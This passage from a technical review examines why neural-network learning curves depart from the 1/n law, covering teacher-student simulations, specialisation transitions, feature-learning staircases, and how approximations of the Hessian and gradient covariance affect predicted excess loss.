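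The change was smaller in wider networks and slightly larger in deeper ones. The bound seems to predict that it should grow with width. Kiselev and Grabovoy suggest that it did not because wider networks have smaller individual weights and because they reached lower losses on this easy task. The lower losses alone may explain the result, since losses close to zero tend to differ little from one another.

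*Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to transformers, the type of network used in most language models. For the main test, the team trained an image transformer on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and saved its weights. They then added data batch by batch and recorded the change in mean loss, which followed the expected straight line on a log-log plot. They did not retrain the network as the data grew, so even an untrained network should have given a line of the same slope, provided its loss varied between images.

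Petrov and colleagues also checked the shared-minimum assumption and report that it becomes more accurate with more data. This is expected, because the difference between the gradients of Lₖ and Lₖ₊₁ at any fixed weights also shrinks as 1/k. The movement of the weights can still matter, since steps of this size account for all of the improvement in test loss in the 1/n law.

### Averaging over nearby weights

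A single set of weights may not represent the loss surface around it, so *Robust Convergence of Loss Landscapes through Distributional Averaging* (Kiselev, Meshkov and Grabovoy, 2026) averages the squared change, (Lₖ₊₁(w) − Lₖ(w))², over random weights near a minimum. The paper proves that this average falls at least as fast as 1/k² and describes the convergence as quadratic. However, the faster rate comes from squaring the change, and the typical change in the loss itself still falls as 1/k.

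The proof allows a different minimum for each k, but its formula for the change in loss omits the new example's gradient, which in effect again assumes that the old minimum is also a minimum of the new loss. In the experiment, Kiselev and colleagues plotted the squared change at k = 1, 50 and 100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in 10 classes. They used the same distribution of random weights for every k and do not mention retraining the network for each one. The plots became smoother as k increased, but three values of k are too few to measure an exponent, and even 100 examples are a tiny part of the 50,000 training images.

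The latest paper, *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization* (Kiselev and Grabovoy, 2026), restores the missing gradient, so its theory allows the best weights to move. Its experiment doesn't allow this movement, because it used the same weights for every k, the number of text sequences in the average. Those weights came from a language model with 107 million weights, saved at training step 3,500.

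Kiselev and Grabovoy compared the absolute change at the saved weights with squared changes averaged over random weights nearby. All the measures fell as k grew, but the absolute change fell more slowly, again because it shrinks like 1/k while the squared changes shrink like 1/k².

They also found that restricting the random changes to the directions of highest curvature, fewer than one in a million, gave nearly the same result as using all directions. They interpret this as evidence that these directions capture how the surface changes. Their formula suggests a simpler explanation. Its first term, the squared change at the saved weights, doesn't depend on which directions they sample, and all the other terms shrink as the random changes get smaller. When the random changes are small enough, the first term dominates and the choice of directions hardly matters. With random changes of 0.01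 per weight, the two results no longer agreed.

The 1/n law relies on the quadratic approximation, which was accurate in the experiment for random changes of up to about 0.001 per weight. Beyond that, its error rose sharply. Across 107 million weights, random changes of 0.001 add up to a total distance of about 10. The experiment did not include refitting, so it cannot show how far the best weights move as the data grow, or whether they stay within this range. Refitting also moves the weights in particular directions, and the approximation may fail at a shorter or longer distance in those directions than in random ones.

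### What retraining at each data size shows

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained new networks at each data size. They then tested each network on the others' training sets and counted it as at a minimum if its loss there was low enough. On 1% of the MNIST images, the networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of the data were all at a minimum. On the full set of 60,000 images, only the network trained on all of them was. The minima that training finds on small datasets therefore stop being minima when much more data is added, contrary to the shared-minimum assumption.

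The move raised a fully connected network's accuracy on test digits from 67.5% after training on 60 images to 97.7% after training on all 60,000. The better weights already had a low loss on the small datasets, but training did not find them. Fan and colleagues argue that these weights occupied too small a region of weight space compared with worse solutions, and that extra data shrank the regions around the worse solutions faster.

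They also measured how far the weights could move in random directions before the training loss passed a fixed threshold. If the loss surface kept the same shape, this distance would not depend on the amount of data. For the fully connected MNIST networks, the largest distance fell roughly as n^−0.18 over three orders of magnitude, so the loss surface around the minimum became steeper as the data grew. The simple derivation would not account for this because it treats the Hessian as constant.

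These comparisons involve tenfold or larger increases in data, so they do not show whether the weights moved in many small steps or a few large jumps. The formula −H⁻¹g/(k + 1) applies only to small steps, and large jumps can make a learning curve fall faster than 1/n.

### Judging whether a dataset is large enough

Kiselev and colleagues propose treating a dataset as large enough once the average squared change in the loss surface falls below a chosen threshold. They argue that further examples then change the surface too little to matter for training. They offer this criterion as a complement to accuracy and test loss.

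At fixed weights, the number of examples needed to pass the threshold depends mainly on how much the loss varies between examples. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 10⁻⁸, any network would pass at about 5,000 examples. Two tasks with the same variation would pass at the same number of examples, even if doubling the data would halve the excess loss in one and cut it by only 5% in the other. A classifier that has learned nothing and gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has the same loss on every example, so at those weights the change from adding examples is zero from the start.

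A threshold on the effect of one example also leaves out how many examples an engineer could add. If the gain per example falls as k^−(1+β), doubling a dataset of k examples brings a total gain of order k^−β, which may be large even when each example contributes almost nothing.

The criterion is better suited to deciding how many examples are needed to measure a trained network's loss. To find out whether more training data would help, an engineer has to measure the learning curve by refitting the network on training sets of several sizes.

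## Why curves fall faster than predicted at medium data sizes

The 1/n law relies on a quadratic approximation, which fails when there are too few examples because the fitted weights, w*ₙ, lie too far from the best weights, w*∞. In simulations of small networks, the excess loss is then larger than the law predicts, so it has to fall faster than 1/n to reach the predicted line. The loss in these networks also drops more abruptly once the training set reaches a certain size, as hidden units that had acted alike begin to specialise.

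### The next term

Since the displacement δ is of order n^−1/2, one might expect the neglected δ³ term to add something of order n^−3/2 to the excess loss. But displacements in opposite directions are almost equally likely, and their cubes nearly cancel. What remains is of order 1/n², and so is the δ⁴ term. The formula for the displacement, −H⁻¹g, also needs a correction, because it ignores the difference between the curvature of the training loss and that of the test loss. This too has an effect of order 1/n². The total is

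mean excess loss ≈ p/(2n) + A/n²

where A is a constant that Müller and colleagues describe as of order p². Even in linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic, the mismatch in curvature alone makes A about p²/2 if the inputs are normally distributed. (The same mismatch causes the much steeper fall just past the interpolation threshold.)

*Asymptotic expansion of the risk of maximum likelihood estimator* (Sheena, 2015) derives A for any smooth model that can represent the true distribution. Unlike the first term, A depends on how the model's probabilities curve as the weights change, and its formula has both positive and negative parts. A negative A would make the learning curve shallower than 1/n.

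A direct calculation gives A = 0.75 for a fair coin, so the excess after ten flips is about 0.050 + 0.0075. For a coin that lands heads once in a hundred flips, A is about 41, because errors in estimating a small probability are large relative to that probability. A formula in *Asymptotic efficiency of M.L.E. using prior survey in multinomial distributions* (2019) implies that the fair coin's mean training loss is below L∞ by 1/(2n) + 0.25/n². At this order, the test loss is therefore further above L∞ than the training loss is below it, so their midpoint slightly overestimates L∞.

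When A is positive, the local slope is −(1 + s), where s is the share of the excess that comes from A/n². The slope therefore lies between −1 and −2. Suppose that the network with 108 weights has A = 27,000, a value chosen for illustration:

| Examples | 54/n | 27,000/n² | Excess loss | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.216 | −1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.081 | −1.33 |
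| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.034 | −1.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.0135 | 0.0017 | 0.0152 | −1.11 |
| 8,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0004 | 0.0072 | −1.06 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 examples cuts the excess by a factor of 2.7, while going from 4,000 to 8,000 cuts it by a factor of 2.1. The two terms are equal at n = 2A/p, which is 500 examples here. If A grows as p², this crossover grows in proportion to p, so it always occurs at the same number of examples per weight, here 4.6.

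The slope changes slowly. Over a tenfold range centred on the crossover, from about 160 to 1,600 examples, the formula gives a fall by a factor of 32, exactly what a power law with an exponent of 1.5 would give. Someone who measured only that range could easily mistake the curve for one. The formula is doubtful at the lower end, though, because when the second term is as large as the first, later terms are probably large too.

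### Simulations with a known answer

Müller and colleagues tested the formula in 1995 on a CM-5, a parallel computer on which each curve took three to five hours. A journal version, *A Numerical Study on Learning Curves in Stochastic Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, followed in 1996. They created a "teacher" network with random weights. For each random input, the teacher calculated the probabilities of four classes, and the program drew the correct answer from them. A "student" network of the same design then trained on n such examples. Because the student could match the teacher exactly, the first term had to be p/(2n). The networks had up to 256 weights and the training sets up to 32,768 examples, and each curve was an average over 128 to 512 training sets from one teacher.

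For the network with 108 weights, the test loss was linear in 1/n up to about 400 examples, but with a coefficient of 24 instead of the expected 54. Near 400 examples, it began to fall faster than 1/n. To isolate the second term, Müller and colleagues subtracted 54/n from the loss. The remainder fell as 1/n² between about 500 and 3,000 examples, then stayed flat. Above about 3,000 examples, the loss followed the 1/n law, with a fitted coefficient of 57.

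The first straight line must lead to a floor higher than L∞, as if the student were a smaller network that could not represent the teacher. If the line led to L∞, the excess at 400 examples would be 24/400, or 0.06, less than half of the 0.135 that the 1/n law gives, but just beyond the bend the excess was above the 1/n law. The low coefficient at the start therefore does not mean that the student did better than the theory predicts.

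At large n the other networks also came close to the law:

| Inputs, hidden units, outputs | Weights | Predicted coefficient of 1/n | Measured coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 4, 4 | 88 | 44 | 47 |
| 8, 8, 4 | 108 | 54 | 57 |
| 16, 8, 4 | 172 | 86 | 98 |
| 16, 10, 4 | 214 | 107 | 104 |

Three of the four coefficients are too high, which a small remaining A/n² term could explain. The network with 214 weights (the paper gives 212, but its layer sizes imply 214) reached the 1/n range at about 5,000 examples, or 23 per weight. The network with 108 weights needed 28 per weight, so the threshold grew roughly in proportion to network size, as expected if A is of order p². At the same ratios, the network with 256 weights would need 6,000 to 7,000 examples to reach that range. Müller and colleagues warn that the 1/n range shrinks as networks grow and eventually lies beyond the largest training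 set they could simulate.

### Hidden units that act alike

An expansion around the best weights can explain the 1/n² range but not the bend at 400 examples. Müller and colleagues attribute the bend to a change in how the student uses its hidden units.

Suppose the teacher has two hidden units, with incoming weights u and v, and both affect the output in the same way. The average of u and v strongly influences the output, so a student can estimate it from a few examples. The difference between u and v has a weaker influence. As long as noise hides this difference, a student does best on new data if both of its hidden units copy the average. With more examples, the student can detect the difference, and its units move apart, one towards u and the other towards v. Which unit moves towards u is arbitrary, since swapping the two leaves the output unchanged. Physicists call this change permutation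 symmetry breaking, or specialisation.

*The committee machine* (2018) places this transition at about two examples per input for a network with two hidden units. Below that point, the best estimates of the two units' weights are identical. Networks with a single unit or with several layers of linear units have no such transition.

Müller and colleagues tracked the change by pairing each student unit with a teacher unit, using the pairing that gave the best match, and measuring how well their weights agreed. Agreement rose from 0.35 at 100 examples to 0.9 at 8,000, where 1 is a perfect match. This rise was more gradual than the bend in the loss. Both changes were steeper in larger networks.

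The coefficient of 24 suggests that the units were only partly alike. Under the p/(2n) rule, it corresponds to 48 weights. If all eight hidden units were identical, the network would in effect have only 17 weights, nine going into the hidden units and eight coming out. The comparison is rough because the rule does not hold for a network that cannot represent the truth.

Poor starting weights did not cause the bend. With few examples, students reached the same test loss whether they started from random weights or from the teacher's own, so training on a small set moved even a perfect student to the symmetric solution. The starting point mattered only at large n, where random starts led to somewhat worse minima, although the coefficient of 1/n was almost the same, at 56.

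### How a small change in data can cause a large drop in error

Physicists had already found much sharper drops in simpler models. In *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby studied perceptrons, networks with a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weights can take only certain fixed values, the error can fall suddenly from a high level to a low one. If the weights can vary continuously, the error falls gradually and eventually follows an inverse power of n.

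Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, explain such drops by counting. A candidate setting of the weights that errs on a fraction ε of inputs fits n examples without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If Q candidates have this error, about Q(1 − ε)ⁿ of them remain after n examples. A network that fits its training data perfectly must be one of the remaining candidates, so its error depends on how many bad candidates there are and how fast the data eliminate them. *Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues, 1990) had already shown that the learning curve depends only on how test performance is distributed over all possible networks before training.

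Take a perceptron with 100 weights, each of which is either +1 or −1, and a teacher of the same kind:

| Wrong weights | Error rate | Number of candidates | Mean survivors after 100 examples | Mean survivors after 145 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 100 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 15 | 25% | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 53,000 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

After 100 examples, the data have probably eliminated every candidate with one wrong weight, but tens of thousands with 15 wrong weights remain. The student therefore cannot improve gradually by getting a few more weights right. Its error stays high until more examples eliminate the candidates with an intermediate number of wrong weights, and then only the teacher's weights are left.

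Haussler and colleagues prove that for very large perceptrons of this kind the error must be zero beyond 1.448 examples per weight. This is an upper limit, and a less rigorous calculation from physics puts the actual drop at 1.245. The standard bounds based on the VC dimension predict perfect learning only when the number of examples is of order N^3/2 for N weights, which is far more when N is large. Under the counting argument, one curve can also have several drops if the candidates cluster at several levels of error. A cluster causes no drop of its own if the data eliminate it while a larger cluster with a higher error still survives.

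When the weights are continuous, a student can always get a little closer to the teacher, so the gap around the right answer disappears. Networks with several hidden units can still have a similar trade-off between a solution's error and how much of weight space it fills. Solutions in which the units act alike fill a large part of weight space but have a moderate error. Specialised solutions have a lower error but fill a much smaller part, so they dominate only when the training set is large enough to outweigh the difference in volume. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, calculated the error for networks with very many hidden units. When the number of examples is proportional to the number of inputs, the error settles at a level above zero. It drops abruptly only when the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights.

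### How much carries over to modern networks

For large networks trained on text, speech and photographs, error falls more slowly than 1/n. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured in 2017 were all well below 1. Müller and colleagues had expected a bend and a fall faster than 1/n in most practical applications, since engineers usually have more than five examples per effective weight. In the simulations the teacher was no larger than the student, so the student eventually had nothing new to learn, whereas real datasets contain rarer patterns as they grow. Where a network has more weights than training examples, an expansion in powers of 1/n does not apply.

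Specialisation is more general, but its form depends on the network. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, studied networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The loss stays on a plateau up to a critical number of examples, then declines smoothly and eventually falls as 1/n. Without noise in training, the plateau ends at about 0.57 examples per weight, and noise lengthens it. With the S-shaped units common in the 1990s, the same kind of network instead jumps to the specialised solution.

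In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) also find a smooth change for ReLUs when training is noisy, but a jump when there is almost no noise. The disagreement with Afanah and Rosenow may arise because they fix the length of each unit's weight vector, while Pérez Ortiz and colleagues let it vary and penalise large weights.

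The training algorithm also affects where the drop occurs. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues calculated that an ideal learner could match a noiseless teacher perfectly from one example per weight. They trained students with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs by ordinary gradient descent, and these specialised only at about 2.3 examples per weight with ReLUs and 2.5 with S-shaped units. With fewer examples, the students fitted the training data without matching the teacher's hidden units, which Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call memorisation. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports that in wider networks, too, an algorithm may fail to find the specialised solution even when the data favour it.

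Hidden units can specialise at different data sizes. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) find several transitions as the data grow, because the units with the strongest effect on the teacher's output need the fewest examples. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), the second layer of a network with two hidden layers can specialise only if the first has done so. The second layer specialises abruptly if all its units affect the output equally, and more smoothly if their effects vary.

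All of these results come from artificial data, networks with one or two hidden layers, and a teacher with the same architecture as the student. They make it plausible that large networks also learn features one after another as their training sets grow, but they do not show that learning each feature visibly bends the curve.

### Why many small drops look smooth

Suppose a task consists of many features, and missing feature i adds 1/i² to the loss. Suppose also that a network learns each feature all at once, when the training set reaches a size inversely proportional to the loss from missing it. If the first feature takes n₁ examples to learn, feature i takes n₁·i².

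| Examples | Features found | Loss from missing features |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 1 | 0.645 |
| 4n₁ | 2 | 0.395 |
| 16n₁ | 4 | 0.221 |
| 64n₁ | 8 | 0.118 |
| 256n₁ | 16 | 0.061 |

Each successive fourfold increase in data comes closer to halving the loss, so the curve approaches a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The steps also become harder to see because they get smaller and, on a logarithmic axis, closer together. Learning the tenth feature removes about 10% of the remaining loss, and learning the hundredth removes about 1%.

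More generally, let feature i contribute i^(−2a) to the loss, with a above 0.5. Finding m features takes a number of examples n proportional to m^(2a), and the remaining features leave a loss proportional to m^(1−2a). The loss is therefore proportional to n^(−(1−1/(2a))). *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a layer-by-layer learning method on an artificial task with several layers of structure, when the final step of the task is linear. Each feature has a sharp threshold in the limit of very many inputs. In experiments with a few hundred inputs, the thresholds blurred and the staircase became smooth.

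A network also makes errors in the features it has already found. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculate that each found feature adds a loss of order d/n, where d is the number of inputs, and so the number of weights going into one hidden unit. The total is proportional to the number of weights in use divided by n, much as in the 1/n law, except that the number in use grows with the data. While it grows, the loss falls more slowly than 1/n. Once the network has found every feature, the loss follows the 1/n law. In their experiments, student networks trained with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, followed both slopes when they had about as many hidden units as there were features to find. At the largest data sizes, their loss was slightly higher than predicted because they never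 found about 5% of the weakest features. The calculation is not a full proof, and the jumps occur only for certain kinds of unit. A single ReLU, for example, learns its direction without a threshold.

The spacing of such drops determines whether a curve is shallower or steeper than 1/n. In the example above, the drops spread over an ever wider range of data sizes, so the curve is shallow. If a is below 0.5, the later features are almost equally strong, so a small increase in data makes many of them learnable. Nguyen and Barbier tested a teacher with 100 hidden units and a = 0.3. Just before the 1/n range, the loss fell faster than 1/n, as in the 1995 simulations.

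You can't reliably tell from the shape of the curve whether the learning behind it is sudden. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), which is mainly about training time, points out that step-like learning of single features can add up to a falling curve of any shape. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a score can also rise sharply while the network improves gradually. If an answer takes ten steps and counts only when all ten are right, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%. To detect real thresholds, Wortsman Zurich and colleagues measured how well their method had recovered each feature separately. The strong features appeared first and the weak ones later, each close to its predicted data size.

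## What is lost when the curvature of the loss is approximated

The 1/n law requires two matrices, the Hessian H and the gradient covariance C. Nobody can compute either in full for a large network, so researchers use approximations that take less computation. These can make the predicted excess loss far too high or too low, but they seldom change its slope, so they are unlikely to explain why most networks have shallower learning curves than the law predicts.

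The Hessian of a network with p weights has p² entries, which is only 11,664 for the network with 108 weights. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that storing the exact Hessian of ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would take about 200 terabytes of memory. The law also requires the Hessian's inverse, and the time to compute it grows as p³.

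### Why a constant error leaves the slope alone

The law gives an excess loss of K/(2n), where K = tr(H⁻¹C). Suppose that an approximation yields cK instead of K. The logarithm of the predicted excess is then

log c + log K − log 2 − log n

If c is the same at every n, the first three terms are constant and the slope on a log-log plot is −1, whatever the value of c. An approximation that is wrong by a factor of 300 shifts the whole curve up or down and leaves the exponent alone. If c varies with n, the slope changes by

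d(log c)/d(log n)

To turn a slope of −1 into −0.35 over a thousandfold range of data, c would have to grow by a factor of 1000^0.65, or about 90. If an approximation stays within a factor of two of the truth in either direction, c can change by at most a factor of four, which changes the average slope over the same range by at most about 0.2.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix

Let z be the outputs of a network, J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, and A the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a single example, the Hessian is

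JᵀAJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)∇²zₖ

The first term is the curvature the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the weights. The second comes from the curvature of the outputs, weighted by each output's error. With squared error, the error is the residual, the prediction minus the correct value. With cross-entropy, it is the predicted probability of a class, minus 1 if that class is correct. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first term.

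A network with two weights and the output w₁w₂x shows what the Gauss–Newton approximation loses. If both weights and the input x are 1 and the residual is r, the squared-error loss (with a factor of ½) has curvatures of 2 + r and −r, while the approximation gives 2 and 0. The approximation is good in the steep direction, but it completely misses the curvature in the other direction, where one weight rises as the other falls.

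Large networks follow a similar pattern. Kiselev and Grabovoy drop the second term because they need only the largest curvatures. They cite earlier studies that attribute these few large values, roughly one per class, to the first term and the many values near zero to the second. The small curvatures matter just as much for the excess loss, since every direction, steep or shallow, adds 1/(2n) when C = H.

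The second term vanishes if the outputs are linear in the weights. In ReLU networks it is zero only for pairs of weights in the same layer. Naganuma and colleagues state that it vanishes in ReLU networks altogether, but the two-weight network is a counterexample, since a ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged. The formulas that Petrov and colleagues derive for transformers keep the term even for weights in the same layer, because attention and normalisation are curved functions of their inputs.

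If the network can represent the truth, the residuals average to zero for every input at w*∞, and so does the dropped term. The Gauss–Newton matrix is then exact at the point used in the 1/n law. In practice, researchers evaluate it at the fitted weights, where it is only approximate. If the approximation makes the predicted excess 20% too high at 1,000 examples, and this error shrinks as n^−1/2 to 2% at 100,000, the predicted exponent is too large by an average of only 0.035 over that range. If the network can't represent the truth, the residuals don't average to zero for every input even at w*∞, but the error in the predicted excess settles at a constant percentage and the exponent remains 1.

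### The Fisher matrix and the gradient covariance

The gradient covariance C averages the product of each example's gradient with itself, using the correct answers in the data. The Fisher matrix F averages the same product over answers drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. For cross-entropy loss with softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, F equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. If the predicted probabilities are right, F, C and H are equal.

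Thomas and colleagues compared the three matrices during training. H and F soon became nearly equal in size, while C pointed in almost the same directions but was larger. They also proved that the differences between the matrices are bounded by a measure of how far the predictions are from the truth. This measure can be large even when the loss is low, because a single answer that the network gave a tiny probability can dominate it.

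The size of C depends strongly on which examples are used to measure it. For a classifier with two classes that gives the correct answer a probability q, an example adds to C in proportion to (1 − q)² and to F in proportion to q(1 − q):

| Probability of the correct answer | Contribution to C | Contribution to F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
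| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 | 99 |

C is much smaller than F on training examples that the network has fitted confidently, and much larger than F on new examples where the network is confidently wrong.

This can produce an error that changes the slope. Suppose a network fits 1,000 training examples with q = 0.999, but a million with q of only 0.9. The ratio of C to F on the training data then rises from 0.001 to 0.11. An engineer who estimated tr(H⁻¹C) from these data, using F in place of H, would predict an average slope of about −0.32 even if the true slope were −1.

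### How C is related to H

Replacing C by H turns tr(H⁻¹C) into p, the number of weights. The substitution is common in studies of training noise, where many researchers assume the two matrices are at least proportional. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that even the units differ. Doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C.

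They trained networks until they fitted all or nearly all of the training data, then measured both matrices within single fully connected layers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the steepest directions of H were also close to the natural axes of C. The average correlation between different directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation. Along the 1,000 steepest directions of a layer, the gradient variance c followed a power of the curvature h:

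c ∝ h^γ

With squared error, γ was close to 1, as proportionality requires. With cross-entropy, it reached about 1.4. Within one network, γ fell from layer to layer towards the output, so a single power law may not describe the whole network.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing examples of the same class. Swapping one example for another changes a layer's input, and a small change in the layer's weights would have the same effect on its output. The gradient then changes by roughly the curvature of the loss on that example times the change in weights. C therefore depends on the average squared curvature of single examples, whereas H is their average curvature. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, and at most the average times the largest value. A power law that holds over a wide range must therefore have γ between 1 and 2.

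Each example has one dominant direction of curvature. With squared error, the size of this curvature is unrelated to its direction, which gives γ = 1. With cross-entropy, the dominant directions of the examples with the largest curvature tend to line up with the steepest directions of the whole loss. When Zhang and colleagues gave all examples the same dominant curvature, γ fell towards 1 for cross-entropy but hardly changed for squared error. They do not explain why the two losses differ.

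In tr(H⁻¹C), each direction contributes c/h, which is proportional to h^(γ−1). With γ = 1, all directions contribute equally. With γ = 1.4, a direction with a thousand times the curvature of another contributes about 16 times as much, so p approximates the trace poorly. If γ and the curvatures do not change with n, the error from using p is constant and the slope of the learning curve stays the same. Zhang and colleagues measured C on training data the networks had already fitted, not at w*∞, so their values of γ may not apply exactly to the 1/n law.

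### Eigenvalue cut-offs and ratios of traces

Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, and small errors in them cause very large errors in H⁻¹. Thomas and colleagues therefore discarded every eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest. A lower cut-off sometimes made their estimates of tr(H⁻¹C) very noisy, and a higher one made them far too low.

The damage to the predicted height can be large. Suppose that a network has 10,000 weights, C = H, and the i-th largest curvature is 1/i². Only 31 curvatures pass the cut-off, so the predicted excess loss is more than 300 times too small. The slope is still −1, because the same 31 pass at every n. If the cut-off were instead 1/n, about √n curvatures would pass and the predicted slope would be −0.5. (Networks that learn weaker patterns as the data grow have an effective dimension that really does increase with n.)

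The substitute that requires the least computation is tr(C)/tr(H), which needs no inverse and only the diagonals of the matrices. If C = αH, the true trace is pα, but the ratio is just α. The ratio can therefore compare networks of the same size but doesn't measure the effect of size. It also gives almost no weight to shallow directions with noisy gradients. For example, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and gradient variances of 1 and 0.04, the true trace is 1 + 4 = 5, so the shallow direction causes four fifths of the excess loss. Yet including that direction raises the ratio only from 1 to 1.04/1.01, or about 1.03.

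### Tests of Takeuchi's criterion

Takeuchi's criterion, tr(H⁻¹C)/n, estimates the gap between test and training loss. Thomas and colleagues knew of no earlier test of it on deep networks. They trained logistic regression and four kinds of small network on 5,000 to 50,000 images, shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels so they could compute the matrices exactly. The criterion followed the gap closely across designs, datasets and training settings, and the trace of H alone did much worse. They also trained networks on 2,000 images of house numbers with 0% to 100% of the labels randomised. The criterion tracked the gap more closely than the number of weights did. Substituting F for H made almost no difference, but the ratio of traces overestimated small gaps.

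Naganuma and colleagues extended the test to more than 5,000 networks, including VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million weights. They focused on the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and its outputs are nearly linear in them. As a rough guide to how close a network was to this regime, they used the number of weights per training example. Within each combination of network and dataset, they varied settings such as the learning rate, and correlated the ratio of traces (with F for H) with the measured gap:

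| Network | Dataset | Weights per example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.93 |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 269 | 0.76 |
| 6 layers, fully connected | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.43 |
| 3 linear layers with skip connections | Shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 2 layers, fully connected | Shrunken MNIST | 0.09 | −0.31 |
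| 3 layers, fully connected | Shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.77 |

(Skip connections carry the input of a layer past it to a later one.)

Except for the linear network, the criterion did well where weights far outnumbered examples and failed where there were 10 to 50 examples per weight. The derivation of the 1/n law would suggest the opposite. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the linear regime restores the conditions the criterion needs, including a full-rank Hessian. They infer full rank from the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares the network's outputs on different examples. But on the training set this matrix has only one eigenvalue per output per example, so a network with more weights than eigenvalues must have directions in which the training loss is flat. They also didn't measure how close to linear the networks were.

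Overconfidence may be a simpler explanation for the high correlations. Naganuma and colleagues calculated C and F on held-out images, where a confidently wrong prediction adds about 1 to C and almost nothing to F. The ratio of traces therefore measures overconfidence on new data. A network that overfits usually becomes overconfident, so the ratio could rise and fall with the gap even if the 1/n law did not apply. Thomas and colleagues also used test images, so the same doubt applies to their results.

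Using the ratio of traces instead of the full matrices does not explain the failure on the three-layer network, because the full matrices also gave a negative correlation, −0.68. The approximation did matter for the two-layer network, where the full matrices gave a weak positive correlation of 0.27 and the ratio of traces gave a negative one. Some of the three-layer networks may not have reached a minimum, as the criterion requires, because they trained for only 300 steps, with learning rates as low as 0.0001. But the three-layer linear networks trained on the same schedule, and their correlation was 0.90.

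Naganuma and colleagues report that a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures and found that information criteria often had negligible predictive power when the test data came from the same source as the training data. The criteria were highly predictive for some kinds of shifted test data.

None of these correlations tests the exponent. In the 2026 study, all the networks in a row of the table trained on the same number of examples. Replacing 1/n with n^−0.35 would multiply every prediction in the row by the same number and leave the correlation unchanged.

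### Flat directions

Some of the flat directions that leave H⁻¹ undefined are harmless, such as the one that shifts every softmax score by the same amount. The second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is diag(q) − qqᵀ, where q is the vector of predicted probabilities. Multiplying this matrix by a vector of ones gives q − q = 0, because the probabilities sum to 1.

In the network with 108 weights, each of the four outputs has nine weights of its own. Adding the same nine numbers to each output's weights changes all four scores by the same amount for any input, so 9 of the 108 weights are redundant. The predicted excess loss therefore falls from 54/n to 49.5/n. The figure of 54/n still holds for a network with a reference class, which has no such redundancy. Every example's gradient is also zero along these nine directions, so one can leave them out of the trace.

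ReLU networks have a further redundancy. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and any bias, while halving its outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. With ReLUs, the same network would lose eight more directions, one for each hidden unit, leaving 91. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls this kind of symmetry a boring technicality if nothing else is going on. He is interested in how flat directions differ between regions of weight space, which reflects different ways of modelling the data.

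If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect, but they matter again as soon as an outgoing weight becomes nonzero. The number of flat directions therefore depends on the values of the weights, and no fixed list of redundant weights can account for it.

The quadratic approximation can also fail along nearly flat directions. When C = H, the fitted weights miss the best ones by about 1/√(nh) along a direction with curvature h. If h is one millionth and n is 10,000, this distance is 10, probably far outside the region where the loss is quadratic. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 100 million examples. Damping makes H⁻¹ finite, but it doesn't make the loss along such a direction any more quadratic.

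### Singular learning theory

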